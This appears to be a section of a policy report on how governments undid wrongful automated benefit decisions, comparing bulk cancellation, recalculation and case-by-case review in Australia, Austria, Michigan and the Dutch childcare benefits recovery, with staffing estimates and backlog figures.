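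The formula also omits fairness to people who have repaid valid debts. If an agency cancels only what people still owe, those who paid promptly end up worse off than those who held out. Australia avoided this by refunding paid debts as well as cancelling unpaid ones, though people who had sent in payslips still had reason to feel aggrieved.

On balance, Australia was right to cancel the averaged debts in bulk. The government had made the demands without lawful authority and had failed to keep the records needed for a quick review, so it was reasonable for it to bear the loss.

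### Austria's recalculation

Austria's employment service, the AMS, did not have to cancel anything because it could work out the correct benefit from information it already had. The AMS bases unemployment benefit on a person's previous net earnings. When it calculated those earnings, it deducted an unemployment insurance contribution of about 3 per cent from everyone, including people who earned too little to pay it. This understated the low earners' former pay and reduced their benefit.

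A low earner from Linz challenged how her benefits were calculated, and on 3 July 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled for her. The AMS now has to recalculate benefits for about 250,000 people, who will get an average of €400 and at most about €2,500, according to Krone's *“AMS Victims” Will Receive Up to 2,500 Euros This Year*. They do not have to apply. Heute's *AMS muss 135 Millionen nachzahlen* reports that someone who used to earn €2,000 a month before tax is due 95 cents a day, or €28.50 for a 30-day month. If people had to claim such small sums, many would probably never get them.

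The total cost is still uncertain. The government expects to pay about €135 million, which an opposition member of parliament feared would not be enough. But 250,000 payments averaging €400 would come to only €100 million, and Heute earlier put the number of people at about 100,000.

In Krone's *AMS-Chef zu Nachzahlung*, AMS head Johannes Kopf called the problem a legal question, not a calculation error. He has a reasonable case, since a lower court accepted the AMS's method in 2023, and the notes accompanying Austria's 2008 law cutting contributions for low earners said that benefits should stay the same. But the statute itself did not say this, and the higher court held that the notes were not enough.

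People will not get back everything they lost, because the AMS used the wrong calculation for 18 years but the law limits back payments to three, as News' *AMS muss Nachzahlungen an 250.000 Menschen stemmen* reports. The three years run back from 22 September 2026, when the AMS received the ruling, and the government wants to suspend the time limit so that nobody loses money while waiting for a recalculation. People who also received social assistance may gain nothing, because the provinces could reclaim some of that assistance once the back payment arrives. The social affairs minister, Korinna Schumann, hoped to coordinate the two but could not promise this for every province, according to Heute's *AMS zahlt Arbeitslosen das Geld für drei Jahre zurück*.

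Austria is also moving to bring back the old calculation. OTS's *AMS-Nachzahlungen* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee voted unanimously on 2 December 2026 to confirm the automatic back payments and write the full deduction into the statute. If parliament passes the bill, benefits will return to the lower level on 1 January 2027. The ministry hoped to finish the back payments by the end of 2026, though Heute gave January 2027 as the target.

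### Repaying students after biased checks

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, repaid students after biased fraud checks. The fault was in how DUO chose whom to investigate, so recalculating the grants would not have corrected it. Some of the students it repaid may well have broken the rules.

A second review of each file could have separated the students who broke the rules from the innocent ones, but it would have left the bias in place. Reviewers would have seen only the files that DUO had selected unfairly, while students who had broken the same rules but escaped selection kept their money. Repaying the whole group removes that unequal treatment, but it also returns money to some people who were not entitled to it.

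## Reviewing cases one by one

Michigan and the Dutch childcare benefits office mostly reassessed decisions one by one, each on its own file, instead of cancelling them in bulk. Some of Michigan's accusations of dishonesty were true. The Dutch office had wronged parents in several ways, often in one year and not the next, so no single rule could have identified its bad decisions. Michigan finished its review about two years after it stopped auto-adjudication. At the end of 2025, six years after the all-or-nothing rule ended, the Dutch office had finished nearly all its assessments but still had thousands of objections to settle.

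### Michigan's fraud findings

Staff at Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined its automated findings, apparently starting with those that no person had ever looked at. They had to decide whether each file showed an intention to deceive. Michigan could instead have cancelled the findings in bulk, because the agency's records showed which ones MiDAS had made alone.

If staff found no intent, the penalty no longer applied, but the original overpayment could remain. In the earlier example of a US$3,000 overpayment with a US$12,000 penalty, someone who had already paid everything would be owed a refund of the US$12,000 and any interest charged on it. Before the *Bauserman* class action was settled, the agency had returned some of the money it took.

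By February 2017 staff had reviewed a first batch of automated cases, roughly 22,000 if the 93 per cent error rate is right. Subtracting that batch from the totals in the completed review, published later that year, gives a rough count of the automated cases staff reviewed afterwards.

| Fraud findings from 2013–15 | Reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first batch (estimate) | 22,000 | 20,500 | 93% |
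| Computer alone, later cases (estimate) | 18,200 | 13,700 | 75% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 9,900 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 44,100 | 70% |

The estimates depend on the agency having counted cases the same way both times. If it did, reviewers upheld a larger share of the later automated findings than of the first ones, though a quarter is still a very poor rate for accusations of fraud. The first batch may have contained the weakest cases, or the reviewers may have become stricter.

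The review left out findings that people had appealed, so someone who had appealed and lost could be worse off than someone who had never replied to the agency. Australians were in a similar position if a tribunal had upheld their debts calculated by income averaging.

Reviewing the automated fraud findings individually was probably a mistake. It preserved about 6,000 of the 40,195 findings, and some 34,000 people had to wait while staff worked out which ones to keep. The agency could have withdrawn every automated fraud finding at once, kept its claims for ordinary overpayments, and assigned its reviewers to the cases an investigator had handled. It would have lost some valid penalties, but it could have tried to prove the most serious ones again with proper evidence.

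### How a Dutch parent's claim is assessed

The Dutch government had no list of the parents it had wronged, so parents had to come forward themselves. The government created an agency, the Uitvoeringsorganisatie Herstel Toeslagen (UHT), to assess and pay them. About 69,600 parents registered, according to the finance ministry's progress report for the last four months of 2025 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). Registration closed at the end of 2023, although UHT still accepts late applications from people with a good excuse.

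A parent could qualify on three main grounds. The benefits office might have treated them with bias, applied the rules too harshly, or wrongly attributed their debt to intent or gross negligence. For bias, UHT looks for five things:

- The office stopped the allowance without assessing the parent individually.
- It asked for far more documents than it needed.
- It put the parent through a "zero tolerance" investigation.
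- It noticed that information was missing but did not ask for it.
- It refused or cut the allowance over the slightest irregularity.

Suppose a parent registered in June 2021 because the office had cut her 2012 allowance to zero, saying she had not replied to its letters. UHT first quickly checked the information it held on her. If this showed she was a victim, she received €30,000. If not, UHT told her it had not yet established that she was a victim, and she waited for the full assessment.

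In the full assessment, a personal case handler took down the parent's account, while UHT checked its systems for what had happened in each year. The parent then received a form explaining, year by year, what the office had done and how UHT judged it. If UHT meant to refuse compensation for any year, it first had to consult an independent panel, the Commissie van Wijzen ("committee of wise people"). The panel had dealt with about 34,500 cases by the end of 2025 and disagreed with UHT in just over 3 per cent of the cases it handled that year. UHT followed the panel's advice every time, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministry answers to questions from the lower house.

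The parent could also ask for her file. This mattered most if she disagreed with the result, because she could hardly dispute the office's account without the records behind it. She could object to UHT, which usually took advice from another independent committee, and then appeal to a court.

### The flat payment of €30,000

The Dutch first planned to calculate each parent's compensation before paying it. That was slow, and the parliamentary inquiry's report of December 2020 made the delay very hard to defend. The following week the cabinet promised €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. The tax administration then knew of about 9,000 victims, according to the tax publisher Nextens, and the junior minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, thought the flat payment would be enough for roughly half of them.

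To be paid by 1 May 2021, parents had to apply by 15 February. The magazine LINDA. reported that 25,946 people did so. In a quick check, UHT found nearly 15,500 of them eligible and provisionally refused about 9,500. Of the eligible applicants, more than 11,000 got their money on time. About 4,400 did not, partly because of an error and partly because UHT could not reach them by telephone.

Registrations then rose from about 31,300 in April to 42,000 in June. The flat payment probably explains part of the increase. A parent who had lost €2,000 could now receive as much as one who had lost €20,000, and nobody whose loss turned out to be smaller than the payment had to pay anything back. But the inquiry and the fall of the cabinet had also made the affair front-page news, and many genuine victims may have realised only then that they could apply.

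The €30,000 payment got money to many parents years before UHT could assess them fully. It did not shorten the queue for full assessments, because few parents left it. By the end of 2025 UHT had recognised 43,753 parents, and only 3,337 of them had taken the payment and declined a full assessment. Parents had good reason to stay in the queue, because a full assessment could bring more money and they could not claim for additional damage without one.

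Van Huffelen was nevertheless roughly right about the amounts. Some 26,500 parents, about 61 per cent of those recognised, ended up with no more than €30,000. Some of them declined the full assessment, so UHT must have carried out about 23,000 full assessments that did not increase the payment. UHT was spending much of its time assessing parents it had already paid enough, although those parents did at least get an explanation and, in many cases, an apology.

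### Five years of assessments

The Ministerie van Financiën figures show how the queue grew and shrank. The number waiting is registrations minus completed assessments.

| Date | Registered | Completed in total | Completed since previous row | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2021 | 31,325 | 1,607 | – | 29,718 |
| 2 December 2021 | 49,491 | 5,333 | 3,726 | 44,158 |
| 30 December 2022 | 59,417 | 20,435 | 15,102 | 38,982 |
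| 31 December 2023 | 68,376 | 34,911 | 14,476 | 33,465 |
| 31 December 2024 | 69,251 | 57,479 | 22,568 | 11,772 |
| 31 December 2025 | 69,577 | 69,218 | 11,739 | 359 |

UHT became much faster, but for two years new registrations offset much of the gain. In 2022 it completed about 15,000 assessments, but the queue fell by only 5,000. The queue dropped sharply only after registration closed and UHT, which by then had more than 2,000 staff, completed over 22,000 assessments in a year.

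The parent in the example was one of the first 42,050 to register. If UHT had worked in order of registration, it would have reached her around the end of April 2024, nearly three years later. In practice, some parents waited less time and others waited longer.

Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 12 February, called the assessment of all of the roughly 69,000 applications an enormous milestone. The total includes 9,062 people who declined a full assessment, most of them after failing the quick check. UHT carried out 60,156 full assessments. By March 2026 it was still trying to reach 33 parents and had yet to send final decisions to another 180.

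### Missed deadlines

Dutch law lets people put pressure on an agency that decides too late. A parent can send the agency a formal notice of default, after which it may owe them a penalty. If it still does not decide, the parent can go to court, and the judge can set a new deadline with a further penalty for missing it.

By the end of 2025, parents had sent UHT 52,163 default notices, and UHT had paid them more than €59 million in penalties. UHT ruled on about 96 per cent of the notices within the ten weeks the law allows. But it missed 14,083 (79 per cent) of the 17,937 deadlines that judges had set for the decisions parents were waiting for.

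On 3 June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Sandra Palmen, the junior minister responsible for the recovery operation, accepted this in a letter dated 3 July, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She conceded that the system for assessing damage could not handle so many parents in time and had therefore not complied with the law. A penalty helps when an agency is neglecting a case it could decide, but UHT did not have enough staff to decide all its cases. A court order could therefore move one parent's case forward but could not speed up decisions for everyone.

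### Objections and files in 2026

The share of parents who objected to their full assessment fell from 24 per cent in the year to June 2024 to 17 per cent in the year after. It was 18 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a written exchange with members of parliament, ministry officials attribute the fall to changes in the assessment process but do not say how much each change contributed.

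The lower rate did not reduce the backlog. Across all its schemes, UHT received 5,713 objections in 2025 and closed 5,597, so the number open rose from 8,587 to 8,703. In February 2026, about 7,400 parents had an open objection to their full assessment. The government wanted to finish those by the end of the year, but at the 2025 pace that would take 16 months even if nobody else objected. In March it was revising its forecast. Settlements had become more common and fewer new objections were likely, so the target was still possible, but UHT would have had to work considerably faster than before.

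Parents often gained by objecting. Of the objections that UHT formally decided, 21 per cent succeeded in full and another 16 per cent in part, usually because UHT recalculated the compensation or looked at a year it had not yet assessed. Nearly half of all closed objections ended without a formal decision, often in a settlement. Courts upheld only about 6 per cent of completed appeals, but UHT reached agreement with the parent in around 45 per cent, so the cases left for the judges were probably weaker than average. At the end of 2025, 1,823 appeals were still open.

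The advisory committee took much of the time. When it advises on an objection, UHT has 12 weeks to decide and can add another six. In the last four months of 2025, the committee alone took an average of 21 weeks after receiving a complete file, down from 28 weeks in 2024. From February to September 2025, UHT also tried handing objections to an outside contractor. It stopped after computer problems and difficulties transferring cases left the work no faster.

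About 2,500 of the open objections concerned whether the parent was a victim at all, and UHT gave these priority. Among these, it first handled objections from people who had no children or had never received the childcare allowance. It had received 277 such objections in total and had dealt with all but ten by the end of 2025.

Compiling files had been another bottleneck. UHT at first offered a "personal file" with almost every document about every allowance a person had ever received, which took so long to put together that most requests had to wait. An advisory committee led by Van Dam recommended replacing it in 2025 with a smaller file of records relevant to the claim. When UHT called 2,376 parents who had asked for the old version, 1,207 said they no longer needed any information.

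Even the smaller file could run to more than a thousand pages, and staff had to black out other people's details. UHT prepared 13,547 files in 2025, taking an average of 91 days for each. The average fell to 45 days in early 2026, mainly because UHT blacked out less, gave clearer instructions and added staff. New redaction software helped little. Roughly 900 parents were still waiting in March, most of them with objections that UHT had not yet reached. UHT also tried giving lawyers less redacted files in confidence, but the lawyers saw little point in it, since it saved only a few hours and they could not always show the file to their clients.

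### Victims the first check missed

The quick check wrongly turned away many people, at least by UHT's later standards. By March 2026, UHT's full assessment had recognised 14,805 parents whom the quick check had missed, about a third of everyone UHT recognised. When members of parliament asked what this meant for the check's reliability, the Tweede Kamer answers only repeated the number.

The quick check was bound to miss some victims, because UHT did not have the parent's account of what had happened or much time to search the records. Those it missed had to wait for the full assessment to get money that other parents had received in 2021, and they could easily have taken "not yet" to mean no. More than 5,000 people declined a full assessment after failing the quick check, and some of them may have been victims.

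Far fewer people won recognition later. UHT had recognised only 92 parents on objection after refusing them in the full assessment, and officials thought the courts had added at most a handful. This suggests that the full assessment rarely missed a victim, though many objections to such refusals were still open.

It could also mean that the full assessment was too generous. The main thing it added was the parent's own account, which a UHT rule often required the agency to accept. The 14,805 may therefore include both victims the first check missed and people the full assessment should not have recognised as victims.

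### The claim that 20,000 parents were not victims

On 15 June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. *NRC* relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments and on internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), *NRC* also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored several internal warnings, and that the mistake had delayed help for real victims.

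If the figure is right, nearly half of the 43,753 recognised parents should not have qualified. At €30,000 each, that group would have received at least €600 million.

The dispute is about the letters the benefits office sent parents when it checked their claims. Each year the office compared the claims with annual statements from childcare providers. If a statement was missing or differed significantly from the claim, the office wrote to the parent asking for information and enclosed a form to return. Parents who did not reply got a reminder and then possibly a final letter. If they still did not reply, the office could reduce the allowance, even to zero.

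Palmen (2026) reports in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Palmen (Financiën)* that the office sent an average of about 193,000 of the first letters a year between 2007 and 2018, and that 87 per cent of parents replied to either that letter or the reminder. That would leave about 25,000 cases a year without a reply. The same parent could appear in several years, and not all of these parents lost money or applied to UHT. But the group was large enough that a mistake about unanswered letters could affect thousands of claims.

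### How the records went missing

In 2020, officials based UHT's rules on the CAF 11 affair and similar investigations of childcare agencies. Staff had handled those cases manually, and the office had no central record of the letters they sent or the replies they received. Officials came to assume that the records of the mass mailings were just as incomplete, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's letter *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (17 March 2026). This seemed correct because staff could find copies in UHT's systems only of letters sent from 2017 onwards.

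UHT therefore required an actual copy of the letter before accepting that the office had been right to cut an allowance because the parent had not replied. If there was no copy and the parent said no letter had come, UHT believed the parent. For most years before 2017 a copy hardly ever existed, so UHT usually decided on the parent's word. UHT could also recognise parents who said they had replied if it could not find the reply.

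In the example, the parent who lost her 2012 allowance would have qualified by saying that she never received the letters. UHT had no way to know whether she was telling the truth, had forgotten a letter from nine years earlier, or was lying, as a few applicants may have been.

Staff had questioned this before 2024. Some doubted that so many letters had never been sent or had never arrived, and one pointed out that information existed about letters from a particular period. Each time, managers confirmed the policy or changed it only slightly, saying that nobody had shown them a reliable record.

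In the summer of 2024 UHT learned of a database that recorded the letters and reminders sent and the replies received. The benefits office was still using it in its ordinary work. According to NL Times, it showed that many recognised parents had received reminders but had not responded. UHT's director, Anne Coenen, told a meeting that this "puts a slightly different light on what we have done so far".

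The ministry asked the government's audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk, to examine the records, and sent the results to parliament in February 2026. The auditors found signs that the mass mailing was standardised and had safeguards, and that the records were consistent. Palmen has since called it implausible that large numbers of replies went missing. The auditors also looked up 130 parents whom UHT had recognised because of bias, but their remit did not include judging whether UHT had been right about them.

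By the time the audit came out, UHT had finished almost all its assessments. It completed about 19,000 between the end of August 2024 and the end of 2025, apparently without using the database, and in 2025 it recognised another 3,411 parents. The audit may have needed that long, but UHT could have postponed the claims that depended on an unanswered letter and assessed others first.

### The ministry's reply

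Palmen called *NRC*'s account incorrect or incomplete. She argued that an unanswered letter was only one possible sign of bias and never a ground for compensation by itself. A parent might also qualify if the office had applied the rules too harshly or wrongly blamed the parent for the debt.

Her best argument concerns how UHT did its assessments. Once staff found that the office had wrongly cut an allowance over an unanswered letter, they did not look for other signs of bias. A file may therefore give only one reason for recognising a parent as a victim when there were several. Rejecting that reason does not prove that the parent was not a victim, and *NRC*'s sources cannot have known what UHT would have found if it had kept looking.

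Her account of the database is less convincing. In July she wrote that it showed only that the standard letter had been sent, not whether or how people had responded, but the ministry's letter in March had described records of replies as well. She also agreed that a final letter generally meant the office had registered no reply to the earlier ones. Exceptions included parents who wrote back without using the form, replied late or handed in their papers at a tax office counter, where staff did not always register them properly. These exceptions are a good reason to hear the parent's side, but they are unlikely to explain most of the missing replies if large-scale loss is as implausible as she says.

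Nobody can check the figure of 20,000 from UHT's statistics, because UHT did not systematically record what the bias consisted of in each case. It recognised about 34,000 parents as victims of bias in at least one year. If *NRC* is right, nearly 60 per cent of them qualified only because of letters that they had received but not answered. That is possible, given how often the parent's word decided the matter, but the figure is still an estimate by insiders.

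Palmen refused to find out, saying that only a new full assessment of every parent would give an answer, and that this would be impractical and cause great unrest. A random sample would take much less work. Reassessing 400 of the 34,000 would normally estimate the share of mistakes to within about five percentage points, and the ministry could promise in advance that nobody in the sample would lose money. Some cases would remain uncertain, as Palmen says of the files generally, but the ministry could report those separately and give a range.

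Parents do not have to return the money unless they deliberately gave false information or should have known they were not entitled to it. The government had promised this from the beginning, and breaking the promise would mean sending new demands to people who had already received too many unjustified ones. These parents can still apply for further compensation, though Palmen is exploring whether the database could help prevent more undeserved payments under later schemes.

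UHT now uses the database in objections and court cases, so parents with similar histories can get different results. A parent whom UHT recognised in 2022 keeps the money even if the records contradict her, while one whom it refused and who is still waiting for a decision on her objection may lose because of the same kind of record.

### What a stricter test would have cost

Without the database, UHT had to decide whom to believe when there was no letter on file. Suppose that a share g of the parents in this position really were victims. If UHT believes all of them, each genuine victim it protects comes with (1 − g) ÷ g payments to people who were not victims. At €30,000 each, the cost per genuine victim is

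€30,000 × (1 − g) ÷ g

The state wrongly pays out €30,000 for each genuine parent it protects if half the parents are genuine, and €90,000 if only a quarter are. The rule also becomes more expensive as the flat payment rises, so promising €30,000 to everyone recognised made accurate recognition more important.

Under the opposite rule, UHT would have refused anyone who could not prove that a letter had never come. Nobody can prove that, so UHT would have denied every genuine victim in the group the €30,000, the cancellation of their debts and the payments to their children. The benefits office had ruined many of these families over missing paperwork, and the state would have denied them compensation for the same reason.

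It was reasonable to believe the parent in 2020, but much less reasonable to keep doing so for years without properly checking whether the letters were on record, particularly after staff had said they might be. With the database, UHT could have used a fairer test, accepting the parent's word where there was no record and asking for an explanation where the record showed two letters and no reply. A parent who had handed her papers in at a counter could have said so. Some genuine victims would still have failed because they could not remember what had happened or no longer trusted the government enough to explain, but far fewer than if UHT had required proof from everyone.

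The generous rule also hurt genuine victims. UHT would have had to assess people with weak claims under any rule, but once it recognised them, they could ask for their debts to be cancelled and claim for additional damage. They then competed for the same staff as families who had lost their homes.

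## Finding and training staff to take the work back

UHT, the agency that the Dutch government built to compensate parents, grew larger than Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits office that had wronged them. UHT had the equivalent of 2,320 full-time staff in January 2025. A year later, Dienst Toeslagen had 1,840, not counting the recovery operation, according to the trade news site Accountancy Vanmorgen (2026). Those staff, with help from the tax administration and other bodies, ran a benefits system that had paid out about €20.7 billion in 2024.

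### Estimating the staff a review needs

A government planning to review old decisions can make a first estimate of the staff it needs with a simple formula:

workers needed = cases × hours per case ÷ (productive hours a year × years allowed)

If each of UHT's roughly 69,000 cases took 40 hours, the work would take 2.76 million hours. If each worker had 1,400 productive hours a year after holidays, sickness, training and meetings, that would be about 1,970 worker-years. An agency could finish the work in one year with 1,970 people or in five years with 394.

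That estimate covers only case handlers. In January 2023, 62 of the 96 posts in UHT's objections department were for objection handlers, according to *Externe validatie business case Bezwaar UHT* (Louwerens, 2023), a review of the department's plans requested by the ministry. The rest were for back-office staff, team leaders, legal advisers and a manager. At that ratio, 1,970 worker-years of case handling would need about 3,050 worker-years in total.

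UHT used far more. Averaging its staff numbers at the start and end of each year gives about 8,000 worker-years from January 2021 to January 2026, or about 160 hours for every assessment it completed. Much of that time went on other work, such as compiling files and paying parents' children and former partners. Even at 125 hours each, the 11,200 objections UHT closed would account for 1,000 worker-years, only part of the difference.

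The number of hours spent on a full assessment alone is not known. According to the Tweede Kamer, when members of parliament asked how many files one employee could complete in a year, the ministry replied that it could not say because several kinds of staff worked on each file.

Plans for a later stage of the recovery suggest that 40 hours is at least plausible for one part of the work. Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel, a foundation that helps parents claim for additional damage, expected to need about 120 full-time analysts to reach 4,650 settlements in 2026. At 1,400 hours per analyst, that is about 36 hours per settlement. But the 4,650 settlements were a target, and the foundation had already dropped an earlier target of 14,000 a year as unrealistic.

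### How many people the software replaced

Australia had never employed anyone to do most of the work that Robodebt did. Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. When staff later reviewed a sample of old debts, each took between one and a half and four and a half hours. At that rate, about 20 to 65 people could have handled the earlier caseload, but the 783,000 cases planned for 2016–17 would have required between 840 and 2,500. The original investigations may have taken more or less time than the later reviews, but the difference in scale would remain.

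In 2019, Australia needed staff to undo what the software had done, and it could use people who had worked on income reviews. It did not have to rehire hundreds of investigators to check as many people as it had before the software.

Michigan's unemployment agency cut staff around the time it launched MiDAS, but the human review it gave up might not have required many people. MiDAS made 40,195 fraud findings on its own in 23 months. Assuming two hours per finding, 30 full-time investigators could have checked them all before the agency accused anyone. At eight hours per finding, the agency would have needed 120. Re-examining all 62,784 findings over two years, at two hours each, would have required about 45 people.

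These numbers are small because they cover only fraud findings in ordinary years. When the pandemic claims arrived, Michigan moved all its trained investigators to other work. The agency still had staff who could investigate fraud, but too few to do that and process claims as well.

### Building UHT from nothing

UHT started in February 2020 and had to recruit staff while ministers were still writing the rules those staff would apply. Earlier Dutch recovery operations typically took a year to 18 months to start helping people in large numbers. UHT was no faster, and had completed only about 1,600 assessments after 14 months.

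| 31 January | Full-time equivalent staff at UHT |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 420 |
| 2022 | 1,092 |
| 2023 | 1,460 |
| 2024 | 2,122 |
| 2025 | 2,320 |
| 2026 | 1,562 |

These figures come from the Tweede Kamer. The last is hard to reconcile with the Ministerie van Financiën progress report, which gives 1,889 for the end of December 2025, a month earlier. Some of the drop may be from contracts that ended with the year, since UHT had just finished nearly all its assessments, but the two sources may also count staff differently.

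Hiring more staff did not immediately increase the number of assessments completed. UHT had about 40 per cent more staff on average in 2023 than in 2022, yet it completed slightly fewer assessments, about 14,500, down from 15,100. In 2024 its average staff grew by another quarter and it completed about 22,600. New staff need training, and experienced colleagues have to stop their own work to provide it. UHT was also taking on more objections and new payment schemes in 2023, so training is probably not the whole explanation.

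The operation remains expensive even as it shrinks. UHT expected to need about €270 million in 2026 for its remaining schemes, objections, appeals and its own closure. Accountancy Vanmorgen reports that Dienst Toeslagen's own running costs were budgeted at €178 million that year, with another €211 million at the tax administration. The committee that advises on objections needed nearly €30 million more. The committee closed 2,098 cases in 2025, so at that pace its advice would cost about €14,000 per case, almost half the flat payment to a parent.

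### Relying on temporary staff

In its first year UHT asked other government bodies, many already stretched by the pandemic, to lend it lawyers and advisers. Secondments only ever supplied a small part of the staff it needed. According to the Tweede Kamer, only 24 per cent of UHT's staff had government terms of employment on 1 February 2023: 13 per cent were its own employees and 11 per cent were on loan from elsewhere in government. Most of the others were outside hires.

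This was unusual for the Dutch government. *Rijksbreed onderzoek externe inhuur*, a study of outside hiring across central government, found that such hiring accounted for about 13 per cent of spending on staff between 2018 and 2023. That is a share of spending, whereas UHT's figure is a share of people, but this difference is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

UHT had reason to hire this way, because it was supposed to close once it had paid the parents. Permanent employees would then have to find other work in government or be made redundant. But UHT's temporary status also made it harder to keep good people. In exit interviews in 2022, young professionals in particular complained that they had few chances to develop or move up, and saw no long-term future there. Others mentioned routine work, constant reorganisation, and poor computers and offices.

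Departures remained high in 2025, averaging 3.8 per cent of staff a month, or 2.2 per cent after allowing for the planned reduction. At the lower rate, an agency of 2,000 people would have to recruit and train 44 people a month to stay the same size. Sick leave among UHT's own employees averaged 8.3 per cent over the year to February 2026.

Dependence on freelancers caused a different problem in 2025. Dutch law treats a freelancer who works like an employee as an employee for tax purposes, but the tax administration largely did not enforce this until 1 January of that year. The ministry responsible for enforcing the rule was also responsible for the recovery, and the benefits office concluded in 2024 that it could not let all such freelancers go without disrupting that work. It repeatedly offered them employment contracts. Then, in November 2024, it offered to cover the back payments of employee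 insurance contributions that the agencies supplying them might face.

The team handling objections about additional damage fell three months behind because of the enforcement, but by the end of 2025 it had recruited enough people to be fully staffed again. The committee that assessed such damage was even more exposed because it worked entirely with freelancers and interim staff.

Some skills were scarce whatever contract UHT offered. At the end of 2025 it still needed senior lawyers while it was cutting the teams that had done the assessments, and the Ministerie van Financiën admitted that its recruitment efforts had had minimal effect. By March 2026 UHT employed only about 33 full-time equivalents as personal case handlers. It tried to retrain people for other tasks, but someone who has spent three years listening to parents cannot immediately argue a complicated appeal.

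### Why more people were not enough

The objections department is the best documented example of the difference between hiring people and making them able to do the work. In January 2023 it planned to deal with about 14,400 objections by the end of 2026. An objection to a full assessment then took a handler 125 hours, more than three working weeks. The department planned to cut this to 45 hours and then to 27 before the end of 2023, and to take on many more staff from 2024.

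Applying the formula to 14,400 objections, with 1,400 productive hours a year and three years to finish, shows how much depended on that reduction.

| Hours per objection | Handlers needed |
|---|---|
| 125 (starting point) | 429 |
| 90 (average in July 2023) | 309 |
| 45 (first target) | 154 |
| 27 (final target) | 93 |

The department had 62 handlers. Each could finish 11 objections a year at 125 hours per objection, or 52 at the target of 27 hours. Without meeting the target, the department would have needed more than four times as many handlers to finish the same number of objections.

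Louwerens thought the target was unrealistic in the time allowed. He found committed staff working without shared routines. Many handlers used their own templates, and the back office often passed them incomplete files, so they had to search the tax administration's systems themselves. A spreadsheet was the central record of what stage each objection had reached. UHT's analysts put productivity below 50 per cent, but they had to infer it from contracts and standard times because handlers did not record their hours.

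Handlers also spent a lot of time writing long legal replies with many appendices. Several told Louwerens that the advisory committee required these, but the committee denied it. One handler had noticed that the committee's hearings went more smoothly as her replies became shorter. Many of the parents who objected mainly wanted information, such as how an amount had been calculated or whether they were on the FSV blacklist. A phone call might have settled some of these cases, but few handlers called, and some found the conversation too daunting.

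These problems limited how fast the department could usefully grow. It planned to reach 248 posts by July 2025. Louwerens calculated that if handling times fell no further than the first targets, it would need around 380, partly because it also dealt with objections about additional damage and needed support staff. Reaching 380 meant adding a team of 15 every month for a year and a half. The managers who would have to train those teams were already spending much of their time on reports to the ministry and parliament.

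He recommended bringing in complete outside teams with their own managers, who could handle objections while improving the department's methods. This was a sensible response to the shortage of supervisors, but the outside contractor that UHT tried in 2025 did not speed up the work. By the end of that year UHT had received 19,903 objections of all kinds, far more than the plan had assumed, and had closed 11,200.

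UHT automated some of the work. Software robots that operate other programs on screen, as a clerk would, help assemble files for objections and process notices of default. Algorithms also help identify who falls under a scheme and what stage a case has reached, although staff make the decisions. An agency that takes decisions back from software can still automate the collection of documents, and a shortage of trained people is a good reason to do so.

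### Texas and Indiana

Two American states tried to restore their caseworkers six to eight years before Michigan stopped auto-adjudication. Their experience shows what can happen when a government gives up its own staff before trying to take the work back, although both states were reversing outsourcing to private contractors as well as a move to new software.

Texas hired Accenture to run call centres that would take over much of the work of deciding who qualified for food stamps, cash aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state planned to cut many of its own caseworkers' jobs, and experienced workers began to leave when they heard, before the new system could handle their cases. Texas ended the contract in 2007. It could advertise the jobs again, but new caseworkers took time to learn the complicated rules, and the state was still struggling with late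 food stamp decisions a few years later.

Before Indiana's contract with IBM, families dealt with a local caseworker who knew them. Under the contract, they used call centres and online applications, and each staff member handled only one step of a case. Many state caseworkers moved to a contractor's payroll. People complained of lost documents and of losing benefits over small mistakes in the process. The state cancelled the contract in 2009 and adopted a mixed system that kept the electronic files and some of the contractors but let people deal with local office staff again.

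Indiana could move to a mixed system more easily than it could return fully to the old one, because it could reassign people who were already doing the work. Texas had lost staff and had to replace them. In both states, the old offices would have been a much better fallback if the government had kept its caseworkers until the new system was shown to work. Keeping them means paying for two systems for a while, which is hard to justify when the new one is meant to save money on staff.

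### How much skill was lost?

The welfare cases offer little evidence that officials forget how to make decisions once software makes them. UHT's slow start does not prove it, because UHT was a new agency doing a new job, and its staff had no earlier skill to lose. Dutch officials had also continued to decide childcare claims while the risk model chose which ones they checked.

There are signs of a broader decline. From 2010, budget cuts at Dutch government agencies brought more standardised, automated work, fewer staff, less personal contact with the public and a loss of knowledge. But the cuts and the automation happened at the same time, so it is difficult to tell which caused the decline. A proper test would compare how accurately staff decided similar cases before and after they began to rely on software. UHT's figures on hours, vacancies and departures do not measure accuracy.

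By contrast, Services Australia still had staff who could open a file and recognise income averaging more than four years after Robodebt began. Robodebt may not have lasted long enough for that knowledge to disappear. The risk of losing it should be greater with a system that runs for 20 years, because most of the people who did the work without the system will have retired by then.

The Dutch benefits office stopped its intensive supervision, the closer checks on claims, in 2020 because of the affair, and began to restart it in phases only in 2025. Partly for that reason, the government cannot say how much money it loses to fraud and error. Before restarting, the office had to find a way of checking people that was lawful and that the public would accept, which experienced inspectors could not have done on their own. Lost skill is therefore probably not the main cause of the five-year gap.

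The clearest Dutch failure was not using knowledge the government still had. UHT kept former members of the anti-fraud teams away from individual files, which was necessary for parents to trust its decisions. But it also worked for four years without the benefits office's database of letters and replies. UHT could have asked experienced benefits officials how the mailings worked without letting them judge any parent's case.

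## Compensating the people affected

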